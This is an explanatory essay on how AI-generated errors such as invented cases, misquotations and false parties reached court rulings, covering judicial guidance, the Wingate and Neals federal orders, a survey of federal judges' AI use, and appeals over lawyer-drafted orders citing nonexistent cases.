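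Automated checkers don't remove this problem, because false alarms become a larger share of all alarms as errors become rarer. Suppose a program catches 90% of false citations but also flags 5% of genuine ones. If 1% of citations are false, about 85% of its alarms will be mistaken. If only 0.1% of citations are false, about 98% of its alarms will be mistaken. In the Princeton test, 59% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged had nothing wrong with them, even though half of the brief excerpts contained planted errors. A clerk who has investigated forty false alarms in a row probably won't look very hard at the next one.

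Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. A judge may spot a false description of a landmark case from memory, but not of an obscure one. So even when a smaller share of citations are wrong, the judge can have as much to check as before, and the remaining errors may be harder to find.

That invented citations are becoming rarer seems a good reason for people to spend less time checking whether sources exist, since software can easily look up every citation, but a much weaker reason to read less. A court short of time could leave the lookups to software and have a person read in full the authorities on which the result depends. In *H. C. v. Contreras*, that would have meant reading section 6203, which takes less than a minute.

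The equivalent for facts is to read the evidence behind the disputed findings. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats hallucination as inherent in AI summaries of witness testimony and tries to help readers by pointing out omissions and unsupported claims. Software can also help judges check reasoning. According to Solicitors Journal's *AI in courts demands disciplined legal workflows*, Lord Justice Birss has described judges using secure AI to check draft judgments for internal inconsistency. This would catch a judgment that calls a witness unreliable on one page and relies on her on another, but not one that is consistently wrong, as the Fresno ruling was about section 6203.

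### Recognising and researching

The English judiciary's advice on legal research depends on whether the judge could spot a wrong answer. AI may help a judge find "material you would recognise as correct but have not got to hand", but it is a poor way to find new information that the judge can't verify. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary gave the same advice in April 2025, describing AI as best suited to "non-definitive confirmation".

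A judge who has heard hundreds of eviction cases might forget the name of the leading case on notice periods, ask a chatbot, and recognize the name it gives. The judge learned the law separately from the chatbot, so their agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. If a judge who has never handled a shipping dispute asks about salvage at sea, the judge can only consider whether the answer sounds plausible. A confident tone doesn't help, because a study that LLRX cites found no correlation between a model's expressed confidence and its accuracy.

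Demir tested something close to the second judge's position. He gave ten AI models passages from American rulings and asked which of several holdings the cited case stood for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". The six models that generate text, as chatbots do, chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. A specialist might have noticed that the right answer was missing, but a judge new to the subject would have been given a real holding from the wrong case. Most of the six were cheaper models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models may do better.

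The most cautious model chose wrongly in 30% of those questions. It was a decision model, a newer type that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Its caution also led it to answer "none of these" in 26% of the questions that did have a correct holding. For a judge, that mistake is less harmful because it leads to an extra search rather than a false citation.

English judges have an additional reason for care because, according to their guidance, the models' answers about the law often draw heavily on American material. In a study of 2024 models that LLRX summarises, researchers set the same legal scenarios in different cities and found hallucination rates of 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney.

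Judges can also be misled by an answer they recognise. A family judge in California might well have accepted both errors in *H. C. v. Contreras*, since *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.* is the name of a real family case and the words about reasonable apprehension come from the statute. A judge who learned *Chevron* as a student would have recognised o3's outdated answer. Dixon and his co-authors describe a related danger, confirmation bias, in which people accept an AI result because it matches what they already believe. The English judiciary therefore needed its later addition that judges should check even remembered law against a maintained source.

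The advice also allows AI research that a judge can verify. If a chatbot suggests an unfamiliar case and the judge opens it, reads it and confirms that it is still good law, the judge is relying on the case rather than the chatbot. The Sedona paper accepts AI for legal research on this basis, provided that the tool's developers trained it on a comprehensive collection of reputable authorities.

A judge can check a statement that some case decided a point by reading the case, but this doesn't work for a statement that no case has, because there is nothing to read. The Sedona paper suggests using AI to look for relevant law that the parties' filings omitted. The judge can read any case the tool finds, but if it finds none, the judge still doesn't know whether one exists.

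## How AI errors got past judges' own chambers

In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges issued rulings with errors that simple checks would have exposed, and both later acknowledged that someone in chambers had used AI. Judges were responsible for their rulings long before the federal judiciary issued its interim guidance on 31 July 2025, so the two cases test the assumption that a judge who is responsible for a ruling will make sure someone checks it. They don't test the guidance itself, because both judges had withdrawn their rulings before it was issued.

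### The Mississippi restraining order

Henry Wingate, the judge whose staff now print every cited case, issued the ruling with more errors. In June 2025, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a group of teachers, professors, students, parents and organisations sued over House Bill 1193, a new Mississippi law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July Wingate granted the group a temporary restraining order, which blocks a law briefly while the court considers a longer-lasting order.

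Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that an appeals court later found the order had named 11 plaintiffs who were never parties to the case. They included the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University, according to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. The order also attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it, including "critical race theory" and "institutional bias".

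| False or unsupported material | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|
| Eleven plaintiffs who were never parties | The complaint |
| Two officials listed as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them | The complaint |
| Four phrases quoted from House Bill 1193 | The text of the law |
| Declarations (written witness statements) from four people who "may not even exist" | The case file |
| A claim that three universities had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law | The evidence in the case file |
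| A case from another federal appeals court that does not exist | A legal database |

A clerk with only the case file and the text of the law could have found every error except the invented case. Anyone who had worked on the case would probably have noticed the wrong parties just by reading the order, which suggests that nobody who knew the case read it carefully before it went out. The invented phrases were harder to spot. They are familiar from public arguments about DEI, so a reader who knew the subject but not this particular law could easily have accepted them.

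### Wingate's explanation

The state's lawyers pointed out errors on 22 July. The next day the court replaced the order on the public docket with a corrected version dated 20 July. When the state asked the court to restore the original as a superseded order, Wingate refused and called the mistakes "clerical". According to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*, he reasoned that courts may correct inadvertent errors that don't affect the substance of a ruling.

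Wingate explained himself only in October 2025, after Senator Grassley had written to him. He said a law clerk had used Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to synthesise public information on the docket. He said the root cause was "a lapse in human oversight", because the draft had not gone through the usual review.

This account fits the errors, but it is odd that the parties' names were wrong. The docket lists the correct names, and the clerk was supposedly using Perplexity to summarise it. Perplexity either misreported the docket or drew on another source. The search history might have shown which, but Wingate didn't describe the prompts or the answers.

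Wingate also wrote that by "clerical" he meant that the mistakes came from a failure to confirm information and were not errors in "core legal reasoning or the ultimate judgment on the merits". That is a fair description of a wrong name, but it is less convincing for the invented phrases. Vance and Bose (2026) report in *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* that the plaintiffs argued the law was dangerously vague, and a judge can't decide whether a law is vague without knowing its words.

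In the letter, Wingate wrote something close to a personal responsibility clause, calling it "my job to ensure the veracity of all cases cited" in his rulings. But he didn't state whether he had read the draft before it appeared on the docket, or who had posted it there. If a clerk posted the draft without his knowledge, chambers needed better control over what could be filed in his name. If he approved it without reading it properly, the failure was his own, and having a second clerk review drafts would not necessarily prevent it from happening again. Arrington describes him as having signed the order, which doesn't settle whether he had read it.

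### The invented case in the corrected order

Even the corrected version cited a nonexistent case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, as a ruling of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. Robinson notes that the news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation in July 2025. The appeal judges were still discussing it at a hearing on 31 August 2026.

Skipping review of a draft can explain the errors in the original order, but it doesn't explain why the invented case survived the correction. By then the state had formally told the court that the order contained false material, and somebody in chambers had revised the text. They may have fixed only the errors the state had pointed out. One invented party or quotation is a good reason to distrust the rest of a draft, but a list of specific complaints can make the correction look complete once each item is fixed.

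In his letter to the court administration, Wingate attributed "the errors identified" in the state's motion to the missed review. He did not mention *Cousins*, which the news site had questioned about three months earlier. The printing rule he announced in the letter would have exposed *Cousins*, but he described the rule as a safeguard for new drafts, and rulings already on the docket can contain the same errors.

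The corrected order is stronger evidence than the original against relying on responsibility alone. Most judges have little reason to expect anyone to examine a particular citation, but the state's lawyers were already examining Wingate's order, and his name was on it. His chambers still missed a case that a search would have exposed. This was only one order, and haste may explain the error, since chambers replaced the original within a day. Even so, a greater sense of responsibility seems unlikely to have prompted a search.

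### The Fifth Circuit's decision

After the restraining order, Wingate granted a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked parts of the law until a final ruling. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi. Ten days before the hearing, the court's clerk told the lawyers to prepare to argue whether the case should go to another judge because of the AI errors.

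At the hearing, Rob McDuff, the plaintiffs' lawyer, agreed with Judge Jerry Smith that the matter was serious, but said it was "not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the restraining order. In effect, McDuff argued that chambers had failed to verify the draft but Wingate had not delegated the decision. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one appeals judge asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the result.

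McDuff may well have been right. Wingate later granted an injunction favoring the same side, and it would be surprising if a search tool had determined the outcome. But nothing on the docket could prove that McDuff was right. The court had an order that misdescribed the parties, the law and the evidence, and a letter from the judge explaining why. Robinson notes that the appeal court relied on Wingate's own explanation of how the errors arose.

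On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated (cancelled) the injunction and directed the chief judge of Wingate's district to reassign the case to another judge. Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" and wrote that Wingate had issued "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications", a passage that Law360's *'Grave Errors'* also quotes. The court described reassignment as an extraordinary power that it rarely uses, but found that the case met both its tests for reassignment.

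The ruling leaves open whether software did the district court's reasoning. Smith wrote that the court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" had ignored and manipulated the governing law, apparently for the sake of a policy agenda. Smith and Judge Kurt Engelhardt criticised Wingate's work for misreading Supreme Court precedent as well as for its invented material. An appeal court can identify such misreadings without knowing whether a judge, a clerk or Perplexity made them.

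The third judge, Catharina Haynes, in three sentences joined only the final paragraph of the opinion, which vacates the injunction, sends the case back and orders the reassignment. All three judges agreed that the case should be taken away from Wingate, but Haynes did not adopt the majority's language about him or its ten pages of instructions to the next judge. She added that the new judge should make sure teachers remain free to teach students not to discriminate.

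The court imposed no sanction on Wingate and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. The immediate harm fell on the plaintiffs, because Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues. They may ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the appeal. There is no sign in the published accounts that they contributed to the errors, yet they now have to persuade a new judge from the beginning. Reassignment protects both sides from a judge whose care with the case they can no longer trust, but it gives little incentive to check for errors, since a judge with a busy docket loses only one case.

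The Fifth Circuit could compare the two versions of the order partly by chance. Wingate wrote that he had removed the original from public view because people might mistake it for the final ruling and cite it. He also pointed out that the docket recorded the replacement and that the clerk's office would keep a copy. But the appeals judges worked from a copy that the state had attached to a later motion, and they called themselves "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" to have it. Marking the original as withdrawn would have prevented the confusion that worried Wingate and kept the evidence public.

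### The CorMedix opinion

Julien Neals, the New Jersey judge who had banned AI from research and drafting, issued the other faulty ruling on 30 June 2025. Investors had sued the directors and officers of CorMedix, a company seeking approval for a product to prevent or treat catheter-related infections. The investors claimed that the defendants had made misleading statements in press releases, earnings calls and regulatory filings. Neals denied the defendants' request to dismiss the case.

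On 22 July a defence lawyer wrote to the court about errors in the opinion. Grassley (2025), in a letter to Neals, listed three kinds of error. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they denied making, quoted words that did not appear in the cited decisions, and misstated the outcomes of some cited cases. Neals withdrew the opinion the same day Wingate withdrew his order, according to ABA Journal.

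Finding the errors about court decisions required opening the cases, not just looking them up. Finding the misquotations of defendants required checking the complaint or the original document rather than a legal database. Those quotations matter because a judge in a lawsuit about misleading statements needs to know exactly what the defendants told investors.

Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research "without authorization, without disclosure", and against the rules of his chambers and the law school. Legal research would easily explain the false quotations from court decisions, but it less easily explains the words attributed to the defendants, which are a matter of fact. Either the intern used ChatGPT for more than legal research, or somebody made some of the mistakes without AI.

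Both judges blamed people rather than software. Neals attributed the release of the opinion to "human error", and Wingate referred to human oversight. Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* reports that neither ruling went through the usual review in chambers. The judges accepted responsibility, as supporters of a general clause would want, but only after an outsider had discovered the errors.

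The judges' explanations also imply that the normal review would have caught the errors. Neither incident can show this, because the review didn't happen in either one. An experienced clerk would surely have noticed the wrong plaintiffs in the Mississippi order. But a clerk in Newark might not have checked a quotation against the real case it cited, especially if the clerk believed an intern had found it through ordinary research. Knowing that the text came from a chatbot would have given the clerk a reason to be suspicious, but the intern didn't disclose it.

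Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals issued a corrected opinion in late August and again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. The correction took him about a month, compared with a day for Wingate's chambers. The unchanged result is only weak evidence that the invented material had not determined the outcome, because a judge who has already announced a result may be inclined to look for real reasons to keep it. The defendants faced a ruling with false reasons for at least three weeks and had to pay a lawyer to find them.

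### Oklahoma and Argentina

The Queens Daily Eagle, reporting on a proposed New York law, mentions an Oklahoma judge who also admitted issuing fictitious citations generated by AI, but does not name the judge. It cites the admission, along with the Mississippi and New Jersey rulings, as a reason for the bill. The admission alone doesn't show whether the judge or an assistant used the tool, or what checks the ruling went through.

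In 2025, an Argentine court overturned a criminal conviction after a chatbot's phrase was left in the written judgment. Anyone reading the judgment could spot such a phrase without a legal database or knowledge of the case. The error is therefore stronger evidence that nobody read the final text carefully than an invented citation would be. A careful judge could tire of checking citations and miss a false one, but would be unlikely to overlook a sentence in which a program addresses its user.

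The phrase also revealed the use of AI by accident, whereas the Colombian judge in the Cartagena case published the exchange with ChatGPT deliberately. If someone had deleted the phrase before the Argentine judgment came out, the rest of the text could have stayed the same, and the defendant might never have known to object. Deleting such a phrase removes the clearest sign of AI but doesn't require anyone to think about or verify the rest of the draft.

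### How widely federal judges use AI

The significance of a few known failures depends on how many judges use AI. The best estimate for federal judges comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Northwestern University researchers, with the Texas judge Xavier Rodriguez as a co-author. Only the Northwestern researchers saw responses that could identify a judge.

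The researchers randomly chose 502 of 1,738 active federal judges, taking about 29% from each of four groups: bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeal judges. They emailed the survey at the start of December 2025 and closed it on 19 December. In all, 112 judges (22.3%) replied. The response rate ranged from 33.7% among bankruptcy judges to 11.8% among appeal judges, only six of whom replied.

LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that 61.6% of the federal judges who replied to the survey had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work. Of all respondents, 5.4% used a tool daily and 17% weekly, while the other users did so monthly or rarely. Judges used legal products such as Westlaw's AI research tools more than general chatbots like ChatGPT.

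The 60% figure describes the 112 judges who answered, 69 of whom had used AI, though press reports sometimes apply it to all federal judges. If those 112 were a random sample of the whole group, the true share would probably lie between 53% and 70%, but judges chose whether to reply. Those interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, while some who used it may have preferred not to admit it. The share for the original sample would be 14% if none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had used AI, and 91% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the gap between them is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

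The researchers also left out judges on senior status, a form of semi-retirement in which many continue to hear cases. Arrington calls Wingate a senior judge. If he already had that status in August 2025, the survey could not have included him.

Legal research was the most common use, both by judges (30.0%) and by others in their chambers (39.8%), and it is the use most likely to put an invented case into a ruling. The second figure depends on what judges know about their staff. If asked in early June 2025 whether his interns used ChatGPT for research, Neals would presumably have said that his chambers prohibited it. Secret use by staff makes the survey an underestimate, and a judge who doesn't know that a draft involved AI can't apply a rule about checking AI output.

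About a third of the judges permitted or encouraged AI in chambers, 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24.1% had no official policy. Court administrators had offered no AI training to 45.5% of the judges, and another 15.7% weren't sure whether any had been offered. Three in four judges who were offered training attended, so the training gap seems to come more from a shortage of courses than from a lack of interest.

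These figures measure use, policy and training, but not whether judges check the AI's output. A judge who uses Westlaw's AI every day and opens every case it finds is counted the same as one who uses it every day and copies its answers straight into an order. Daily users may be safer than less frequent users because they have learned where the tool goes wrong, or they may have grown used to trusting it. Jaitley and colleagues' figures on frequency can't distinguish these possibilities.

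### Evidence on catching errors

An experiment could directly measure how well judges check AI drafts by giving them drafts with known errors and counting how many they find. Much of the existing research concerns a different kind of tool. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews studies of AI in pretrial release, sentencing and parole decisions, where a program typically estimates the risk that a defendant will, for example, commit another crime. The review compares the accuracy of these predictions with that of human ones and examines how the program's advice affects judges' decisions. It found "substantial gaps" in the research on that effect, including on how responses differ between judges and settings.

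Results about risk scores would apply only partly to draft rulings. Both kinds of tool may tempt a judge to defer, and resisting takes independence. A judge who thinks a score is too high can give it less weight without finding a mistake in it. But a false quotation in a draft looks just like the true ones, so the judge also has to search for it before deciding what to do about it.

Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues' trial with law students comes closer to the problem, because the students who used o1-preview did not catch all of its errors before handing in their work. The students had less at stake than a judge signing a real order, and the model is now old. But unlike collections of faulty rulings, the trial included the work of people who made no public mistake.

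### Errors that nobody has found

When chambers catch an AI error before a ruling is issued, the public almost never learns of it. If a clerk in Newark had compared the quotations with the original decisions on 29 June 2025, Neals would have issued an opinion without the errors, and nobody outside chambers would have heard about the intern. The number of published errors therefore doesn't show how often chambers catch them. Ten published errors could remain from 1,000 if chambers caught 99% of them, or from 20 if chambers caught half.

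The record of failures is also incomplete, because it includes only those that somebody discovered. In both federal cases, the losing side's lawyers complained, one team working for a state attorney general and the other for a large law firm. A tenant without a lawyer is less likely to look up the cases in an eviction order. The winning side's lawyers could find an invented citation but have little reason to look for one in a ruling they like. If these two were the only such federal orders to come to light, the total would be about four if outsiders discover half of them and about 200 if they discover one in a hundred.

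The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts gave no count of judges' own rulings with AI errors when it sent the two judges' letters to Grassley. Its director wrote that the office did not systematically track certain incidents at the national level, referring to action that judges take over suspect court filings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* took this to mean that the office keeps no statistics on judges who withdraw such opinions, but the director's sentence doesn't establish what the office records about judges' own rulings.

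The same blog post advises anyone who loses a case to check the ruling for hallucinations, since this costs less than an appeal. That is sensible advice for the loser. If more people followed it, they would find more errors, so the count of known errors would rise even if judges were checking more carefully than before. A court that wanted to know whether its chambers were improving would therefore have to examine a random sample of its rulings, including ones nobody had complained about.

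## How invented cases in lawyers' drafts became court orders

An invented case can also appear in a ruling when nobody in chambers has used AI, because a judge who has announced a result may sign a proposed order written by either side's lawyer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* describes this practice as "pretty common" in some trial courts. Any invented cases the lawyer took from a chatbot and included in the draft become part of the court's order when the judge signs it.

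Copying lawyers' drafts into orders saves judges a lot of time. In older cases about this practice, the main question was whether the judge had thought independently. Lawyers sometimes exaggerated what a real case had decided, but they had little reason to invent a case, since an opponent could check the citation. A lawyer who trusts a chatbot can now unknowingly cite a case that doesn't exist.

The judge may also see the false case twice, first in the lawyer's brief and then in the proposed order. The second time, it looks familiar and may already have helped persuade the judge.

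### Text the judge did not know was machine-made

The English personal responsibility clause applies to any material produced in the judge's name, so it covers a lawyer's draft once the judge issues it. The English duty to check is narrower and applies only to information from an AI tool. A judge who doesn't know that a lawyer used AI would be responsible for the order without knowing that the duty to check applied.

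California has the same problem, because its Standard 10.80 addresses a judge "using generative AI". The standard also covers material "prepared on their behalf by others", and two conflicting readings of those words appeared on the same day in March 2026. In *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, reproduced in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, an appeal court added a passage to its week-old opinion, observing that the standard appears to apply only when judges or their own staff use AI. James Mixon, a managing attorney at another branch of the same court, writing in a personal capacity in *Citation Laundering* (2026), thought "by others" covered proposed orders from lawyers.

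The appeal court's reading fits the text better, because the sentence begins with a judge who is using AI. But the court called it "equally important" for judges who aren't using AI to verify the citations in lawyers' proposed orders, and had already recommended that the state's Judicial Council consider rules on the subject.

If the duty to verify applied to every order a judge signs, the judge would not have to guess how the lawyer had produced the draft. Some judges have instead put the duty on the lawyers. In Georgia, two Fulton County Superior Court orders, both titled *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2025 and 2026), cover proposed orders as well as briefs, each in a different judge's cases. A certificate reminds the lawyer to check the citations and makes it harder to plead ignorance later. But a judge who would otherwise have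 looked up the cases might rely on the certificate instead.

### Shahid v. Esaam

The first of these two standing orders came eleven days after a Georgia appeals court dealt with invented cases in a divorce. Sufyan Esaam had filed for divorce in April 2022 and notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publication, which means through a public notice instead of papers delivered to her. The trial court granted the divorce in July. In October 2023 Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that Esaam had not tried hard enough to find her. The court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases.

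Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited both cases in opposing Shahid's request, and the order named her as the person who prepared it. The trial judge signed the order with both cases still in it. Shahid pointed them out on appeal and argued that the order was "void on its face". Lynch didn't respond to this in her brief. Of the brief's 15 citations, 11 were to cases that didn't exist or were irrelevant to the argument, and she used one of these to support a request that Shahid pay Esaam's legal fees.

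In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025) wrote for the appeal court that it was "troubled by the citation of bogus cases in the trial court's order". The court made no finding about "who (or what)" had inserted them, and could only speculate that AI was involved. It cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most the law allowed.

Shahid appealed without supplying a transcript of the hearing. In that situation, a Georgia appeal court normally presumes that the trial court followed the law, but the appeal court decided that two nonexistent cases were enough to rebut that presumption.

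### Torres Campos v. Munoz

The order in Torres Campos survived, although the appeal court found it legally defective. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of a dog, Kyra, after his domestic partnership with Leslie Munoz ended. Munoz's cousin, Roxanne Bonar, represented her without charge. Bonar wrote to Torres's lawyer, citing *Marriage of Twigg* and *Marriage of Teegarden* on the importance of emotional well-being and stability. *Twigg* doesn't exist, and the real *Teegarden* has a different citation and concerns financial support for a disabled husband.

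Munoz also cited *Twigg* in a sworn declaration. A paralegal friend had sent her a Reddit article about pet custody by a blogger called Sassafras Patterdale, and she found the case there. A court commissioner, acting as a temporary judge, heard the parties in September 2024, ruled against Torres and told his lawyer to write the order. The lawyer's draft cited both cases, and the commissioner approved it as matching the oral ruling.

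That approval addressed whether the draft recorded the decision correctly, not whether its citations were real. It is also unclear how *Teegarden* ended up in the order. Someone may have mentioned it at the hearing, or Torres's lawyer may have taken it from Bonar's letter. Because there was no transcript, the appeal court could not tell how much either case had influenced the commissioner.

Torres's lawyer discovered the problem only during the appeal. Bonar replied that *Twigg* was "a legitimate California Supreme Court case" and gave a decision date and two more citations, all false. She later admitted that the case didn't exist and that the extra details might have come from AI. The appeal court ordered her to pay $5,000 and reported her to the State Bar.

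The court reasoned that the law gives judges discretion over who keeps a pet, but that they must exercise it according to real legal principles. Relying "in material part" on fictional cases is therefore an abuse of discretion, a term for a serious legal error that doesn't imply bad faith. The commissioner had made that error, because the order cited no genuine case for the factors it applied.

The invented cases might have led the commissioner to give well-being and stability more weight than they deserved. But the court did not hold that those factors were improper or that the commissioner had reached the wrong result. Genuine law might have supported the same decision.

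The third step decided the appeal. Under the rule of forfeiture, a party who could have objected in the trial court but failed to do so usually can't raise the objection on appeal. Torres's lawyer had written the false citations into the order and didn't object to them before the commissioner signed it. The appeal court could have overlooked the forfeiture, but declined because that would have excused the lawyer's failure to check the citations. Because there was no transcript, the court also rejected Torres's separate argument about the correct test for pet custody. It upheld the order.

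### How forfeiture shifts the work to litigants

The forfeiture rule makes sense because correcting a false citation before the judge signs the order is much easier than arguing about it for 18 months afterwards. Without the rule, a lawyer who noticed an invented case could also keep quiet, wait for the result, and reveal the problem only if the client lost.

The objection is that several people failed to look up *Twigg*, but it was Torres who lost his appeal as a result. The appeal court wrote that it was "imperative for both the court and the parties" to verify citations. Because Torres's side had not done so, he could not appeal over the court's own failure. Torres himself was presumably never in a position to check the draft.

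The law firm AALRR says the practical lesson of the case is that lawyers should verify the other side's citations in good time. It notes that Torres's lawyer had not yet faced any sanction, but that the lack of diligence had harmed the client. According to ABA Journal, the federal appeals court in Chicago (the Seventh Circuit) and a federal trial court in Mississippi have also criticised lawyers for missing fake citations in their opponents' filings. A careful client may now have to pay a lawyer to check both sides' briefs and then the proposed order.

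Some litigants have no lawyer to do this checking. Joe Patrice of Above the Law, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote after Shahid that it had been "only a matter of time" before such a litigant missed a fake case and a busy or apathetic judge signed the other side's draft. If courts applied forfeiture strictly to these litigants, the people least able to check would lose most often.

The California court described the circumstances as "highly unusual", and it relied partly on the fact that the losing side had written the order. A litigant whose opponent wrote the order would have a better argument. But the court also held Torres's silence against him, and that reasoning could apply to anyone who had a chance to object to a draft.

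The court was confident that an objection would have prevented the error. That seems likely in a dispute over a dog, where a search would have shown whether the cited case existed, but in *H. C. v. Contreras* the trial judge relied on an invented case even after the other side had exposed it. The objection there at least left the mother free to challenge the ruling on appeal.

### The prosecutor's draft in Payne

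In the next case, a jury convicted Hannah Payne of murder and she received a life sentence. She had followed and shot Kenneth Herring after seeing him leave a traffic accident. Payne asked for a new trial, arguing that her first lawyer should have raised two further defences, citizen's arrest and defence of others. On 12 September 2025 Judge Jewel Scott of Clayton County refused her request in an order that the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, had largely drafted.

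Leslie had used AI to write her briefs and the proposed order, and had not verified the citations. Payne's appeal lawyer, Andrew Fleischman, didn't notice that any were false. Court TV's *Court that denied Hannah Payne new trial cited nonexistent cases* (2026) reports that Georgia's chief justice, Nels Peterson, told Leslie at the March 2026 hearing that the order cited at least five nonexistent cases and at least five others that didn't support the points they were cited for.

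Leslie answered that she had prepared an order but that it "was revised". Law & Crime reports that her draft had 37 pages and the signed order 33, which gives some support to her claim of revision, though a change of layout may explain the difference. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026), however, reports that Scott signed the order as drafted, with the false citations in it. If someone in chambers did edit the draft, they shortened it without checking the cases.

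In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (5 May 2026), the Georgia Supreme Court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and required her to complete 12 extra hours of legal training. The court also found that her account of the errors was incomplete. She had listed *Bryant v. State* as a case that didn't support her argument, but the justices could find no such case, and they identified another misused case that she had not listed.

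The justices cancelled the order and sent the matter back for a new one, which neither side's lawyer may draft. They did not reprimand Scott, but they did "strongly encourage" trial courts to review proposed orders carefully, keeping in mind that a lawyer may have used AI to write them. This advice is not binding, but it answers the question about hidden AI use more clearly than Standard 10.80 does.

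Two justices dissented from the part of the ruling that reprimanded the district attorney's office. Justice Shawn LaGrua accepted that the district attorney "ultimately bears responsibility" for her staff, but thought that she had to be able to rely on them and that she had responded properly by disciplining Leslie and promising new policies. A trial judge might make a similar but weaker argument about relying on lawyers. They owe the court a duty of honesty, but a prosecutor doesn't work for the judge and wants a particular result.

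Torres had lost the point because Torres's lawyer stayed silent, but Fleischman's silence did not hurt Payne. The Georgia justices raised the matter themselves and did not discuss forfeiture. Payne's side had not written the order, and much more was at stake. Either fact might explain the difference. States also have different rules on when an appeal court may raise an error that the parties missed.

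### Henry County Schools v. Grant

Five weeks later, on 10 June 2026, the Georgia Court of Appeals considered another order drafted by a party's lawyer. Three Black former principals had brought race discrimination suits against a school district, which argued that it was immune. The trial court signed an order that the principals' lawyer had drafted. According to Berman's *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, the appeal court found that the draft used federal law on motions to dismiss, confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination, ignored binding Georgia precedent, misquoted cases and relied on at least one hallucinated case.

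The court called it "troubling" that the lawyer had submitted such an order and "regrettable that the trial court failed to identify any of these errors". The second remark was the most direct criticism of a trial judge in the four decisions, and it suggests that the judge's failure went well beyond not looking up a citation. A judge who knew Georgia's rules on motions to dismiss could have noticed, without looking up any cases, that the draft applied federal rules instead.

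*Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court* (Elletson, 2026) reports that the appeal court overturned the order and held that the district was immune from some of the claims. The appeal court decided the immunity question itself instead of asking the trial court to reconsider it using real authorities.

### Whether an invented case should always undo the order

A month before Torres Campos, Mixon (2026) proposed a simpler rule in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*. California would treat fabricated authority as "per se reversible error", so an appeal court would overturn any decision that rested on it, without asking whether it had affected the result. Mixon argued that a court can't review a decision properly when the law behind it doesn't exist.

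The title refers to the tipsy coachman rule, an old American name for upholding a correct result that a judge reached for the wrong reasons. The name evokes a drunk driver whose coach still arrives home. Supporters of the ordinary approach would say that there is no reason to decide a case again if genuine law clearly requires the same result, because the winning party would have to pay for a second, identical ruling even though it may have done nothing wrong.

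Automatic reversal would have some advantages. Appeal judges would not have to guess how much an invented case had influenced the trial judge, and trial judges would know that one false citation could undo weeks of work. It might also discourage lawyers from submitting unchecked drafts, because their clients would lose the orders they had won.

Automatic reversal could also reward the wrong people. In Torres Campos, the losing side had drafted the order, so automatic reversal, if it overrode forfeiture, would have given Torres another chance because of his own lawyer's mistake. A lawyer who expected to lose could leave a false citation in a draft on purpose. Much would also depend on what it means for a decision to "rest on" an invented case. An order might cite 20 real cases on the disputed question and one false case for an undisputed filing deadline. Reversing that order would take up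 both sides' time and money without correcting anything that mattered.

Mixon's argument is more persuasive when the decision depends on weighing facts than when the dispute is about what the law means. An appeal court can usually answer a legal question itself, as the Georgia court did on immunity, so the invented case matters less because the appeal judges can redo the analysis with real authorities. But when a trial judge has to weigh facts, nobody on appeal can know how the judge would have weighed them without the invented case. It is probably better to send those cases back unless the false authority clearly played no part in the decision.

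Without the forfeiture, this approach would have favoured Torres. The commissioner had weighed the parties' well-being, and the appeal court accepted that the invented cases might have affected that weighing. The order also gave a separate reason, that Torres had not seen the dog in the past year and had no substantial relationship with her. But a judge reading the order can't tell whether that reason alone would have been enough.

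### What appeals can enforce

An appeal can correct the error only if someone notices the false authority, and in Payne neither the trial judge nor the defence did. The chief justice of the state's highest court caught it six months after Scott signed the order. Torres's lawyer raised the problem only after the appeal court had dismissed the appeal over a missed deadline and refused a first request to revive it. If that request had succeeded, the lawyer might never have looked up the cases.

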